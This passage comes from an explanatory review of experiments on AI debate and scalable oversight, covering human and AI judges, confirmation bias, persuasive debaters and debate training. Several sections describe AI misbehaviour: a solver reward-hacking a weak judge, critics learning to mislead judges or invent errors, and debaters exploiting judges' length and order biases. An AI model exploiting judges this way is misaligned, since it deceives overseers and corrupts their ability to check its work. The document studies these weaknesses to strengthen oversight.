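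Some weak judges may do better when the AIs cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AIs work through their disagreement together. It beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge can follow an agreed series of steps more easily than it can settle a sophisticated argument. If both AIs were hostile, however, their agreement would give the judge no evidence that their answer was true.

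### People checking an AI that is usually right

A simpler method than debate looked promising in 2022. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI answered hard questions better than either the AI or people alone.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed that data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people whose conversations went beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. People may have done well overall by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the AI's. That strategy requires no skill at spotting the AI's mistakes, and it stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows.

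Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. They chose questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. Each question had two possible answers. The AI gave the right answer to 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions. They gave an initial answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat, which is much like a one-round debate. After the chat, participants were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments didn't significantly increase how much participants improved on their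 initial answers. The arguments did help on the questions that the AI got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The half who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, and the other half 74%. Ten more people did the research with no AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

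Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of later recruits, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants expected the AI to be right, so confirming a detail of its reasoning may have made them surer of its conclusion. The invoice company's overseer could make the same mistake, since it knows that most changes are harmless and that most claims in a covering note will check out.

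Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Some increase in confidence was reasonable because the AI was usually right, and confidence rose less when it was wrong. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions would help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have produced a better result. Neither experiment included a full debate.

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing every oversight method with a control called "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern AI in which any method had beaten this control.

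### Judges who start out mistaken

Debate might counter confirmation bias, because one debater always argues against what the judge already believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote debates about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

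Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultancy. Debate corrected more people than it misled, but its judges were still wrong 42% of the time. Because they had started ten points lower, they finished only about nine points ahead, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, that gap could be chance. When Carro and colleagues also included people who had read a debate before a group discussion, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the combined group.

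According to Carro and colleagues, debate also did better than consultancy in a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and others on disputed claims, though people gained less from debate.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
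| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. Gemma, a very small model, did no better than chance after reading the debates. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. The human results don't fit that idea well, since people were presumably the furthest behind Claude on these topics and still improved. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any of these judges and might do better.

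### Whether better debaters help the truth

A hostile AI would try to be as persuasive as possible, so it matters whether persuasive debaters make judges more or less accurate. Khan and colleagues had AI debaters write several versions of each argument, often sixteen, and used another model to pick the most persuasive. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate when two debaters argued, but less accurate when a lone consultant did.

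Khan and colleagues measured the advantage of truth by giving each AI two Elo ratings, one for its debates on the right side and one for its debates on the wrong side. When an AI debates a copy of itself, the usual Elo formula converts the gap between its two ratings into the judge's accuracy. The AI judge's 76% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% to nearly 350. By the same formula, the 57.6% in Carro and colleagues' experiment corresponds to only about 53. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

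The honest side had more room to improve in these debates about hidden texts. Human judges usually erred because the honest debater argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues likewise found that the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. But they warn that their debaters may not have discovered the best dishonest strategies either. Picking the best of sixteen arguments is also mild pressure compared with training an AI for a long time to win.

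In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters. An AI proposed solutions to hard mathematics problems, a critic argued that each solution was wrong, and a weaker judge, which stayed fixed throughout training, voted eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. None of them saw the correct answers during training.

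Without a critic, the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the fact that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

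This success depended on limiting the length of the critic's messages. In early trials without a limit, the critic came to win almost every time because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

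In one test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. A separate test showed that the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. So even an honest AI that knows the answer may struggle to convince a judge of it. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented errors and the judge easily believed it. Letting the solver reply kept the judge reliable for longer. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, replies made no measurable difference, perhaps because nobody had trained those critics to win.

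More persuasive debaters therefore seem to help judges reach the right answer when the honest side has evidence the judge can check and the rules stop either side from exploiting the judge's biases. No experiment has shown that this benefit keeps growing when debaters are heavily trained on questions where the judge lacks ability rather than information.

### Biases of AI judges

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments, even weaker ones, and sometimes believed quotations that the software hadn't verified. The AI judges were also overconfident, whereas human judges of the same debates tended to be underconfident.

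The order of the answers also affected verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that in a quarter of cases, GPT-4 Turbo reversed its decision when they swapped the two answers and was still more than 98% confident. Human judges who read the debates showed little of this bias. The researchers saw no clear sign that AI judges preferred debaters built on the same model as themselves, though they cite other work that found such a preference.

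Experimenters can limit these biases by running each debate in both orders and capping the length of arguments. These measures only address known biases, and a trained debater may find others.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably help if they are copies of one model. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. They told some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

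In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer (16.5% of the time) than to correct a wrong one (8.6%). In panels that mixed different models, they abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Mixing models may therefore protect a panel, but the judges in mixed panels were also told to adopt different personalities, which could explain some of the effect.

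Human judges did better when they voted without discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would use questions where the judge can see all the evidence but can't answer alone, and where the experimenters know the truth. They could use mathematical claims that have Lean proofs and hide the proofs from the judge. They could also plant flaws in some code changes and leave others sound, which would be closer to the invoice company's problem.

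At each stage, the experimenters would train both debaters further against the same judge. The dishonest debater should be free to choose which subclaims to dispute, as a hostile AI would be. Some judges would decide the whole debate. Others would answer only the last small question, which would directly test the assumption in the theorems. The judges should include both humans and AIs. In the control conditions, a judge would either get no help or hear only from an AI that argues for the answer it prefers.

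An experiment would need about 1,100 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% accuracy. Carro and colleagues had 507 people across all their conditions.

The pattern of the judges' mistakes would be more informative than their average accuracy. If judges rarely erred on the last question, and their mistakes stayed scattered no matter how long the dishonest debater trained, the theorems' assumption would be reasonable for questions of that kind. If the mistakes increasingly fell on subclaims that the dishonest debater had learned to choose, debate would fail against a hostile AI, even if average accuracy were high. The experimenters should also track the Elo advantage of truth from stage to stage. If it shrank as both debaters improved, judges would be less reliable with more capable AIs, which most need oversight.
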